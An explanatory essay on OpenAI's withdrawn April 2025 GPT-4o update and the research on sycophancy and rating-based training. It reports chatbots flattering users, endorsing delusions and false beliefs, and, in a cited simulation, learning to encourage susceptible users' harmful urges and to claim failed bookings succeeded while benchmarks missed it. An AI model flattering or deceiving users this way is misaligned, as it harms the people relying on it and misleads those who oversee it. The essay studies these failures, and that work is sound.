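# When developers may overrule users' ratings: the withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 and after

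## The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

GPT-4o is a large language model that the American company OpenAI added to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024. In April 2025 it was still ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI replaced it with an updated version, which it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users who tried the update before launch had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

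OpenAI released an update that its users' ratings favoured and then withdrew it. Any developer that collects such ratings can have to choose whether to follow them. OpenAI described its own choice in unusual detail, so the episode is a good case for asking when a developer may overrule its users' ratings.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user beyond what the facts or good judgment support. Some definitions are narrower. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several and describes as popular the one by Sharma and colleagues, who define sycophancy as responses that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. That definition fits a model that drops a correct answer because the user doubts it, but it fits less well when a model calls a bad business plan brilliant, because no one can look up whether a plan is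 brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which means adopting the user's position, from praise, which means judging the position, the work or the person positively, and a model can do either without the other.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT-4o update flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

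OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy before the update, and later invoked it against the update. The rule is in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the section on sycophancy, which says that the assistant is there to "help the user, not flatter them", and that when users ask for criticism of their work it should be "a firm sounding board". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) before the rollback that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

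### How OpenAI trained and reviewed an update

In pre-training, a model like GPT-4o learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. OpenAI did some new post-training for each of the five major updates it had made to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

In post-training, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and OpenAI's training system scores them. The system adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of responses more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The process repeats with other prompts.

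Reward signals score a model's responses during training, which makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI uses several at once, measuring such things as whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. Each signal has a weight, and the weights matter as much as the signals because a response can score well on one and badly on another. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

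Before a launch, OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of check. The company's post of 2 May gives enough detail to reconstruct how the April update did on each.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed test sets: maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
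| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

No test at this stage measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI had built them mainly around users who want to do harm, not users who ask for an honest opinion and get flattered. OpenAI also had tests for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to stop a release.

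The last row of the table therefore conflicted with the second. An A/B test gives some users a new version and others the old one, and the company compares their ratings and usage. The result is a form of aggregated approval, which combines many users' ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits into figures that favour one model over another. Expert testing means hands-on trials by OpenAI staff before a launch, which the company calls "vibe checks". The testers are model designers who know the Model Spec well, and OpenAI concedes that their work involves "judgment and taste". They produce no score, but they can notice something that nobody thought to measure.

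### From rollout to rollback

For the April release, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose among these versions. It kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and ran A/B tests on those. The version that stood out was one that staff came to call HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies to those of the other versions and were more likely to return to it daily. HH was to replace GG, the version OpenAI had released in late March.

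OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its release notes, the company described "subtle changes to the way it responds" and a model that was more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It did not mention that the training had used users' ratings in a new way. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

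Over the weekend users posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies. VentureBeat (2025) described one that circulated widely, in which a Reddit user presented a joke plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius, "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and suggested an investment of $30,000. In another case, a user wrote of having stopped taking medication and of hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." At least some of the people who posted such exchanges were testing the model and only pretending to hold delusions. The screenshots are good evidence of what the model would write when pushed, but not of how often it wrote such things to people who were sincere.

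Altman soon admitted that the model "glazes too much", The Decoder reports ("glazing" is slang for heaping on praise). On Sunday 27 April he admitted more broadly that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he added that some parts of it were very good (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025).

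Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. This is much quicker than retraining a model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies from before and after. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote at the time that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes was not the cause of the sycophancy, though many readers had blamed it. The new prompt was a stopgap while the company replaced the model itself.

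That swap began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Altman wrote that by Tuesday afternoon all free users were back on the earlier version, and that paying users would follow. The same day, OpenAI published a short first explanation, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had drifted toward replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Most of what outsiders know about the training and the review comes from the company's second, much longer post, published on 2 May.

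### Launching and withdrawing

OpenAI made two decisions in those days, and a verdict on one of them does not settle the other.

By its own account, OpenAI considered holding back the GPT-4o update, which had good evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model had responded well. In its post of 2 May, the company called this decision "the wrong call" and wrote that, while user feedback was critical to its decisions, it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

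Commentators differ on how bad OpenAI's decision to release the update was, given what it knew at the time. Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, is fairly forgiving in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Lambert estimates that a lab looks at on the order of hundreds of signals before a release, and says that slightly strange models are common, that it is hard to say what is off about them, and that researchers trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Willison (2025) is harsher and says the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

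Lambert has a point, since a company that stopped every update that felt a little odd to someone would release very few. But OpenAI said the vibe checks existed to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, which counts against his point here. Such a check is useful only when the numbers look good and the testers are uneasy, as happened in this case. If the company always follows the numbers when the two disagree, it has no reason to run the check. This argument doesn't depend on hindsight. It also doesn't imply that the company should always follow the testers, and OpenAI has since committed only to letting such doubts block a launch.

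The withdrawal raises the question of a developer's authority to override users' ratings, meaning to ship, train or withdraw a model against what aggregated approval favoured. OpenAI declined to override the A/B test at the launch but did so a few days later, although the test result had not changed. In between, users had complained publicly over a weekend, and OpenAI had spent two days monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". By then, it wrote, the model's behaviour clearly wasn't meeting expectations.

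Neither of OpenAI's posts gives figures from that monitoring or the margin by which HH won its A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, but the most vocal of 500 million users are a small and unusual group. Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior at OpenAI, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality and found it inspiring for brainstorming and design, as VentureBeat reports. Nobody outside the company can tell whether ratings across the whole user base turned negative over the weekend. If they did, OpenAI set aside an old test result in favour of newer evidence of the same kind. If they stayed positive, it made the much bolder decision to set aside the approval of a large number of people because of complaints from a smaller number and its own published standard.

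It is also possible that some people both approved and complained. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that users prefer more flattering answers in a side-by-side comparison but come to hate the flattery once it is everywhere.

People also disagree about OpenAI's motive. Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the backlash. Lambert thinks they mistake a training and evaluation error for malice, and says that staff who train model behaviour at the leading labs are not thinking about user retention at all. That may be true of the trainers, but it is harder to reconcile with the product side of OpenAI, where, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Using that measure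 could help select a sycophantic model even if nobody wanted one.

### What the testers had warned of

Accounts of the launch differ on how much OpenAI knew. According to the company, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing of this update. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the vibe check was done by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told them that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this problem of sycophancy. By their account, the team did its check after the A/B test, when HH was already the favourite, whereas OpenAI's post describes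 the A/B test last.

Both versions can be literally true, since a conversation on Slack is not an entry in a test report, and a complaint about gushing language could be described as a complaint about tone. But they support different judgments of the launch. In one version, OpenAI discounted testers' vague unease, while in the other it put users' approval ahead of a specific warning about behavior that its own Model Spec forbids.

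Neither source is ideal. OpenAI wrote its post within a week of the rollback, with its reputation at stake. The employees spoke months later, some of them anonymously, when the episode was notorious and it reflected well on a person to have foreseen it. Still, the channel probably existed, since several people told the reporters about it and nothing in OpenAI's wording rules it out. It is less clear what its members wrote there before 24 April and who read it. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed as one of its open questions who had been accountable for authorising the release. The answer may yet come out in court papers, since 42 US states have subpoenaed OpenAI for records that include its handling of sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

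### A partial correction

OpenAI described the version it restored, GG from March, as having "more balanced" behaviour. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic two days before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the gains GG had brought in maths, science and coding. So hundreds of millions of people returned to a model that flattered them less than HH had, but still more than Altman thought right. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT, in one version or another, until OpenAI retired it in February 2026.

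OpenAI removed only the version whose flattery had become a public joke. It kept one with a milder form of the same fault because that one was better at other things. VentureBeat quoted Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, as saying that week that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". More skilful flattery would have drawn fewer screenshots. It might also have done just as well in the A/B test, and then OpenAI would have had little to go on besides its testers' unease.

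OpenAI's withdrawal of the update on 28 April can be described in at least three ways. It may have been paternalism, in which the company interfered with its users' choice without their consent and for their own good. It may have been stewardship, in which a company uses its power over a product in the interest of the people who depend on it and answers to them for how it does so. Or the ratings may never have carried a mandate, meaning authority conferred by people's choices. In that case, a thumbs-up was only information about a reply, and OpenAI disobeyed nobody by setting it aside.

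## Reading the ratings: what users approved and how it changed the model

The choice between these descriptions depends on what users had approved. The A/B test favoured HH, the version OpenAI released in April, but by the company's account, no participant had to say whether ChatGPT should flatter all its users.

### What users can express

A developer learns what users think of a chatbot through four main channels. OpenAI saw the first three in its A/B test and the fourth after the launch.

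| Channel | Question it answers | Period | What a user cannot express |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs up or down | Did this reply please the person who asked for it? | The moment of reading | A view of how the model treats people in general |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of these two replies does the user prefer? | The moment of reading | How much better one reply is, or what a month of such replies would be like |
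| Return visits | Did the user come back? | A day to a month | The reason for coming back |
| Public complaints | What do some users dislike enough to write about? | Days to months | How many silent users agree |

Users leave most replies unrated. About 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Meta trained a version of the chatbot on users' reactions. The people who do rate replies differ from users as a whole. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were somewhat more likely than others to give a thumbs up or down. Among those who had given no feedback, the most common reason was not knowing that they could. The survey is old and its sample leaned towards young men who follow AI,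 so it is only a rough guide. But heavy users also have more replies to rate, so the ratings will tend to reflect their tastes more than other people's.

At the time of that study, users also could not change a rating once they had sent it. If someone gave a thumbs-up on Monday to ChatGPT's praise for a business plan and found out on Friday that the plan was hopeless, the thumbs-up would stay in the data.

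OpenAI considers a thumbs-down fairly clear, because it "usually means something went wrong". A thumbs-up is vaguer. At Meta, hearts clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or writing something personal, and people often gave one as a friendly way to end a chat. They seldom gave one to a refusal, even when the refusal was proper. A developer can look at the surrounding conversation to work out what a user liked, although the user judged only the reply. According to OpenAI's help page, rating a reply may allow the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general.

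A side-by-side choice is better controlled, because the same person compares two replies to the same prompt. But *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, complains of having to choose between two replies that were practically identical, or sometimes both wrong. A forced pick looks the same in the totals as a real preference. Some users avoid choosing at all. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, from the same forum, is by a user who resented working as an unpaid tester and deleted the chat whenever the question appeared.

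A developer that measures return visits has to guess why users came back, because it hasn't asked them. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI guesses that a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but people also come back out of habit or loneliness. OpenAI accepts in the same post that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

Users' thumbs ratings are only loosely related to whether they return. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. When the share of thumbs-up was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 5% higher. For a user with a 50% chance of staying, that would mean a chance of about 51%. A similar increase in hearts went with 8% higher odds, and one in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and some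 users who gave thumbs-up may have been keener on the chatbot from the start.

Developers can also study what users type next, such as a correction or a request to try again. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that such follow-ups revealed a good deal about users but that training on them gave mixed results.

Of the four channels, only public complaints let users easily judge a pattern. In one forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user objects that the model "increasingly flatters users with absurd, unearned praise" and complains that OpenAI isn't accountable for such changes. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't express either complaint. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments by about 54,000 users of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit from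 the second half of 2025. Some users tested for sycophancy by deliberately giving the model bad ideas or by trying the same prompt on a rival chatbot. Others compared versions of ChatGPT, or noticed that it reversed its position when they rephrased a question. All of these methods involve looking at several replies together.

Complaints are limited as evidence because the people who make them are self-selected. About 80% of respondents to Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey did not report sharing feedback about ChatGPT outside its interface. The rest mostly used X. People on forums also want different things. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought and valued affirmation.

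### Liking a reply and wanting a policy

In a made-up example, a thousand people each show ChatGPT a business plan, and fifty of the plans are good. The old model praises those fifty and criticises the rest, while the new model praises all thousand. Most people enjoy praise, so they sincerely give the new model far more thumbs-up ratings.

But praise from the old model was evidence that a plan was good, and praise from the new model no longer is. Even the fifty people with good plans have lost that evidence, although their replies look the same as before. None of the thousand users can see this from a single conversation. Someone who liked being praised may also want praise to mean something, so they can consistently give a thumbs-up and later complain that the model praises everything. A thousand approvals of individual replies therefore don't show that anyone approved of the policy that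 produced those replies.

Users in an A/B test use the new model for a while, so their ratings and return visits partly reflect its general character as well as single replies. This is the best reason to run such tests for longer. But each user sees only their own conversations, and OpenAI hasn't published how long its test of HH lasted. In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time", which suggests that the test was too short, or its measures too narrow, to pick up what people thought of the model once the novelty had worn off.

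### Overriding users or obeying them

It is debatable whether the withdrawal overrode users at all. Users in the A/B test had favoured HH, but the most vocal users hated it, so OpenAI could not satisfy both groups with one default model.

Much of the coverage at the time described the withdrawal as OpenAI doing what users demanded. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that the company reversed the update "following widespread complaints" and mockery on social media. Georgetown Law goes further and writes that the model's endorsement of harmful and delusional statements forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". If that description is right, OpenAI can hardly be accused of paternalism, because users asked for the change and got it. OpenAI would still have to explain why the people who complained should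 speak for the hundreds of millions who didn't. It would also have set an awkward precedent, because if an outcry is enough reason to withdraw a model that flatters people, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough reason to bring one back.

On the other description, OpenAI measured what a sample of its users liked, then acted against the result because it believed it was misleading. It then needs a better justification than "users complained", and it owes the users who liked HH an explanation of what was wrong with their approval. This description better fits OpenAI's longer post, which gave the company's own expectations of the model as the reason for withdrawing it.

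OpenAI overruled its users by withdrawing HH unless their overall ratings had turned against it over the weekend, and nothing OpenAI has published settles whether they had. The most useful evidence would be later ratings from the people in the A/B test. OpenAI was following their more informed opinion if those who had preferred HH no longer liked it, but overruling them if they still did.

Even without those figures, the "obedience" description leaves out that OpenAI had to decide for itself which evidence was relevant, even if its decision ended up agreeing with a great many users. The A/B testers were a sample that OpenAI had drawn, and they judged replies to their own prompts. The complainers had selected themselves, but they were judging what the model did to people in general, which was what OpenAI needed to know. Because the two groups were judging different things, OpenAI couldn't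 settle the conflict by counting the users on each side.

### From ratings to behaviour

OpenAI also trained the model on ratings, and training can turn a mild preference in the ratings into a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when this happens. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences supply the reward.

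Take a prompt in which the user has expressed a false belief. The base model, meaning the model before this round of training, gives each possible reply *y* with some probability *p(y)*, and the reward signal gives that reply a score *r(y)*. Training favours high scores but also penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. A number β, the optimisation strength, sets the balance between the two: the larger it is, the more the scores count. If training reaches its ideal end point, the new probability of each reply is

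*q(y) = p(y) × e^(β × r(y)) ÷ Z*

Here *Z* is the average of *e^(β × r)* over the base model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. In this idealised picture, training multiplies the frequency of each existing kind of reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and adds no new kinds.

Now let *g* be 1 for a reply that endorses the false belief and 0 for a reply that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the share of endorsing replies by

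*Cov(g, e^(β × r)) ÷ Z*

Sycophancy rises on a prompt exactly when the covariance over the base model's replies is positive, meaning that endorsing replies tend to have larger reward factors than correcting ones. When optimisation is light (small β), agreement becomes more common if it earns more reward on average than correction does. The proof works for any trait that one can score, so *g* could also mark unearned praise.

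In an invented example, a developer mixes two rewards. The base model agrees with a certain false belief in 20% of its replies and corrects it in 80%, and the optimisation strength is 1. The main reward is −1 for agreement and 0 for correction. Training on this reward alone multiplies the weight of agreement by *e^(−1)*, about 0.37, and leaves the weight of correction unchanged. Agreement then has a weight of 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.074 against 0.8 for correction, so the model agrees in 8.4% of its replies. The developer then adds a thumbs reward of +1.5 for agreement and 0 for correction. If the two rewards are weighted equally, the blended reward for agreement is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.25.

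| Weight on the thumbs reward | Blended reward for agreement | Factor applied to agreement | Replies that endorse the false belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | none | 1 | 20% |
| 0% | −1 | 0.37 | 8.4% |
| 20% | −0.5 | 0.61 | 13.2% |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | +0.25 | 1.28 | 24.3% |

When users' thumbs ratings make up half the reward, the model ends up more sycophantic than it was before training, even though the main reward penalises agreement as much as ever. When they make up 20%, the rate of sycophancy still falls from its original 20%, so a developer who compares the model only with its base version will see an improvement, but the rate falls much less than it would under the main reward alone.

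OpenAI believes that something like this happened to the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams reviewed how HH was trained and found that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In its post, OpenAI is more cautious and lists several changes that may each have contributed, including new uses of memory and fresher data. The company hasn't published its rewards or their weights, so nobody outside can put real numbers into the formula.

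The users behind such a thumbs reward may have only a slight preference for agreement. Suppose, in another invented case, that raters who see both kinds of reply prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a common method of turning choices into rewards, the difference between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, here log 1.5, or about 0.4. If this is the only reward and the base rate of agreement is again 20%, training at strength 1 raises the rate to 27%, and training at strength 10 raises it to about 94%. Anyone who defends the more strongly trained model by saying that users preferred it is relying on a 60–40 split among raters.

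Shapira and colleagues tested their theory by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple way to optimise for a reward without retraining. As the theory predicts, choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

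That is decent evidence for the mechanism, but not for how large its effect is in any product. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and training that reaches its ideal end point, neither of which holds in practice. The reward models also scored correction above agreement on most of the questions, so training on people's preferences does not make a model more sycophantic in every case. Where it does, the developer can in principle subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, and Shapira and colleagues calculate how large the penalty would have to be.

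They also conjecture that people may reward agreement because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Every thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas paid raters usually judge replies to other people's questions. A developer that moves weight from paid raters to users may therefore be moving it towards the more biased source, though Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

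Meta has published the most detailed numbers for a real product. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart and used its predictions as a third reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the chatbot, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts, and kept helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all of them. They then tested each version with users, on at least a million prompts.

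The middle version got 9.7% more hearts than the one trained without them. The version that weighted hearts most heavily got 28% more, so a developer choosing by hearts alone would have picked it. Since about one message in a thousand gets a heart, the 28% rise means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The model's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Its helpfulness, as scored by a reward model that Meta had trained on expert raters' choices, fell by about 4% in the middle version and 16% in the most heavily weighted one. Because people like to end a chat with a heart, training also led the most heavily weighted version to say goodbye for no reason, in one case repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

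Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with false beliefs, so their test is not direct evidence about sycophancy. But it shows how easily a developer can raise approval figures by changing the model's manner. They warn that the reward for hearts, used alone, would give too much weight to a narrow quality, mainly a positive tone.

### What the average hides

The simple rule about average rewards can fail when optimisation is stronger. The earlier model endorses a false belief in 20% of its replies. If nine out of ten of those replies score −1, the tenth, an especially charming one, scores +3, and corrections score 0, then agreement averages −0.6. A developer who checked only that average would expect agreement to become less common. Under very light optimisation (a strength of 0.1), its share does fall slightly, to about 19%. At strength 1, it rises to 37%, because the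 exponential factor for the charming replies is about 20.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation, six months before the GPT-4o update, that something similar can happen with people. The researchers trained small open models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Only 2% of these users were what the researchers call "gameable", meaning here that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to act on these urges. The users' background descriptions contained cues to their character, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

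After training, the model encouraged the susceptible users to act on their urges and gave the other 98% sensible advice. It still did so when the researchers left out the explicit statement that those users were gullible. In another setting, where users couldn't see that a booking had failed, the model learned to tell them it had succeeded. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

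A model can learn to tailor its tricks to individual users, because a user's conversation is full of information about the person who will rate the reply. It usually has no information about the paid rater who will score a reply, so from paid raters it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

Standard tests missed most of this. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the untrained model's.

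An A/B test would count it as an improvement. Suppose that ordinary users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the replies they rate, both before and after training, while the susceptible 2% go from 50% to 90% because the model now encourages them. (These figures are invented too.) The overall rate rises from 59.8% to 60.6%, which in a large test is a clear win for the new model. The whole increase comes from the people the model is harming, while everyone else can truthfully report that it treats them well.

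The experiment used no real users, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. It is therefore evidence of what this kind of training can do, but it doesn't show that any company's training has done it. HH flattered people in general, and nothing published suggests that it singled out vulnerable people. With a model like the one in the simulation, most users would have seen nothing to post screenshots of.

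*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes the worry about averages more concrete. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It measured what it calls disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's picture of reality or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe form, in which the chatbot confirms delusions or makes up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily.

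The cases were also unevenly spread across topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The rate for the whole service therefore mostly reflects tasks in which the problem is rare. Approval was similarly concentrated in Meta's test, where the extra hearts came mainly from role-play, relationship support and companionship.

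In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm got thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Susceptible users in the simulation also tended to approve of such conversations. The study doesn't show that training on thumbs ratings caused this. It also mostly measures potential for harm by having a classifier read transcripts, which is weaker evidence than an experiment with people. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may have a settled wish to defer to the chatbot. Still, the finding means that a developer can't assume that the people a model serves badly will lower its ratings.

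One response is to stop averaging and train the model on each person's own preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this, but concedes that a system that knows a user's values, biases and emotional weak points could manipulate that user and gradually shape the preferences it is supposed to serve. A smaller step, for a developer who only wants to interpret an A/B result, is to break the result down by kind of conversation before trusting the total. If HH's lead in April 2025 came mostly from people asking for personal advice, that would have been a reason to read those conversations before the launch.

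## Checking whether approval and users' interests have come apart

A developer that overrides ratings for its users' sake is claiming that users approve of something that harms them or that they would later reject. OpenAI made a similar claim in April 2025, when it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but it published no measurements to support the claim. More ratings of the same sort can't test such a claim, because they measure only approval. The developer also needs to know how its users are doing, or what they think of the model once they know it better.

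Four research groups have published evidence since late 2025 on whether users' approval has diverged from their interests. None of them studied HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, and their studies differ a good deal in what they can show.

### Liking, wanting and benefiting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes years after they stopped being enjoyable. Benefiting is different from both, since many unpleasant things leave people better off. People benefit from a chatbot if it leaves them, for instance, healthier, better informed or on better terms with their family.

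A thumbs-up mostly measures liking. A return visit is closer to a measure of wanting, although people also return to a tool because it is useful. Neither measures whether the user benefited. Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily, but a model that people found pleasant and hard to stop using would get both results whether or not it did them any good, so these are not necessarily two independent points in HH's favour.

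### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice on personal conflicts, where flattery can harm the user. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Their prompts were 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent a document.

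On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, since the figures for the three kinds of prompt (48, 51 and 47) average 49. On general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the action in 51% of cases and the forum in none, because the researchers had picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On the harmful acts, the models' rate was 47%.

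A high rate of endorsement doesn't prove anyone is worse off, so Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read either a sycophantic or a critical reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or critical chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends.

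| Experiment | People | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

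The participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% of the people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. A warmer tone did not change the effect on people's judgment. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

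People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones, trusted the model more and, in the live chat, were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. So the same treatment raised approval and made people less willing to make amends, within one session and in randomly assigned groups. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a developer can't infer from high ratings that the advice was good.

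It is less clear that the users themselves were worse off. An apology mainly benefits the person who receives it, and Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the chat, so they don't know whether any friendship suffered. In the live chat, nobody had heard the other side, and some participants were presumably right, in which case the critical chatbot would have misled them. For the imagined disputes, Reddit users had at least given a verdict to compare with, but other people may not share their norms.

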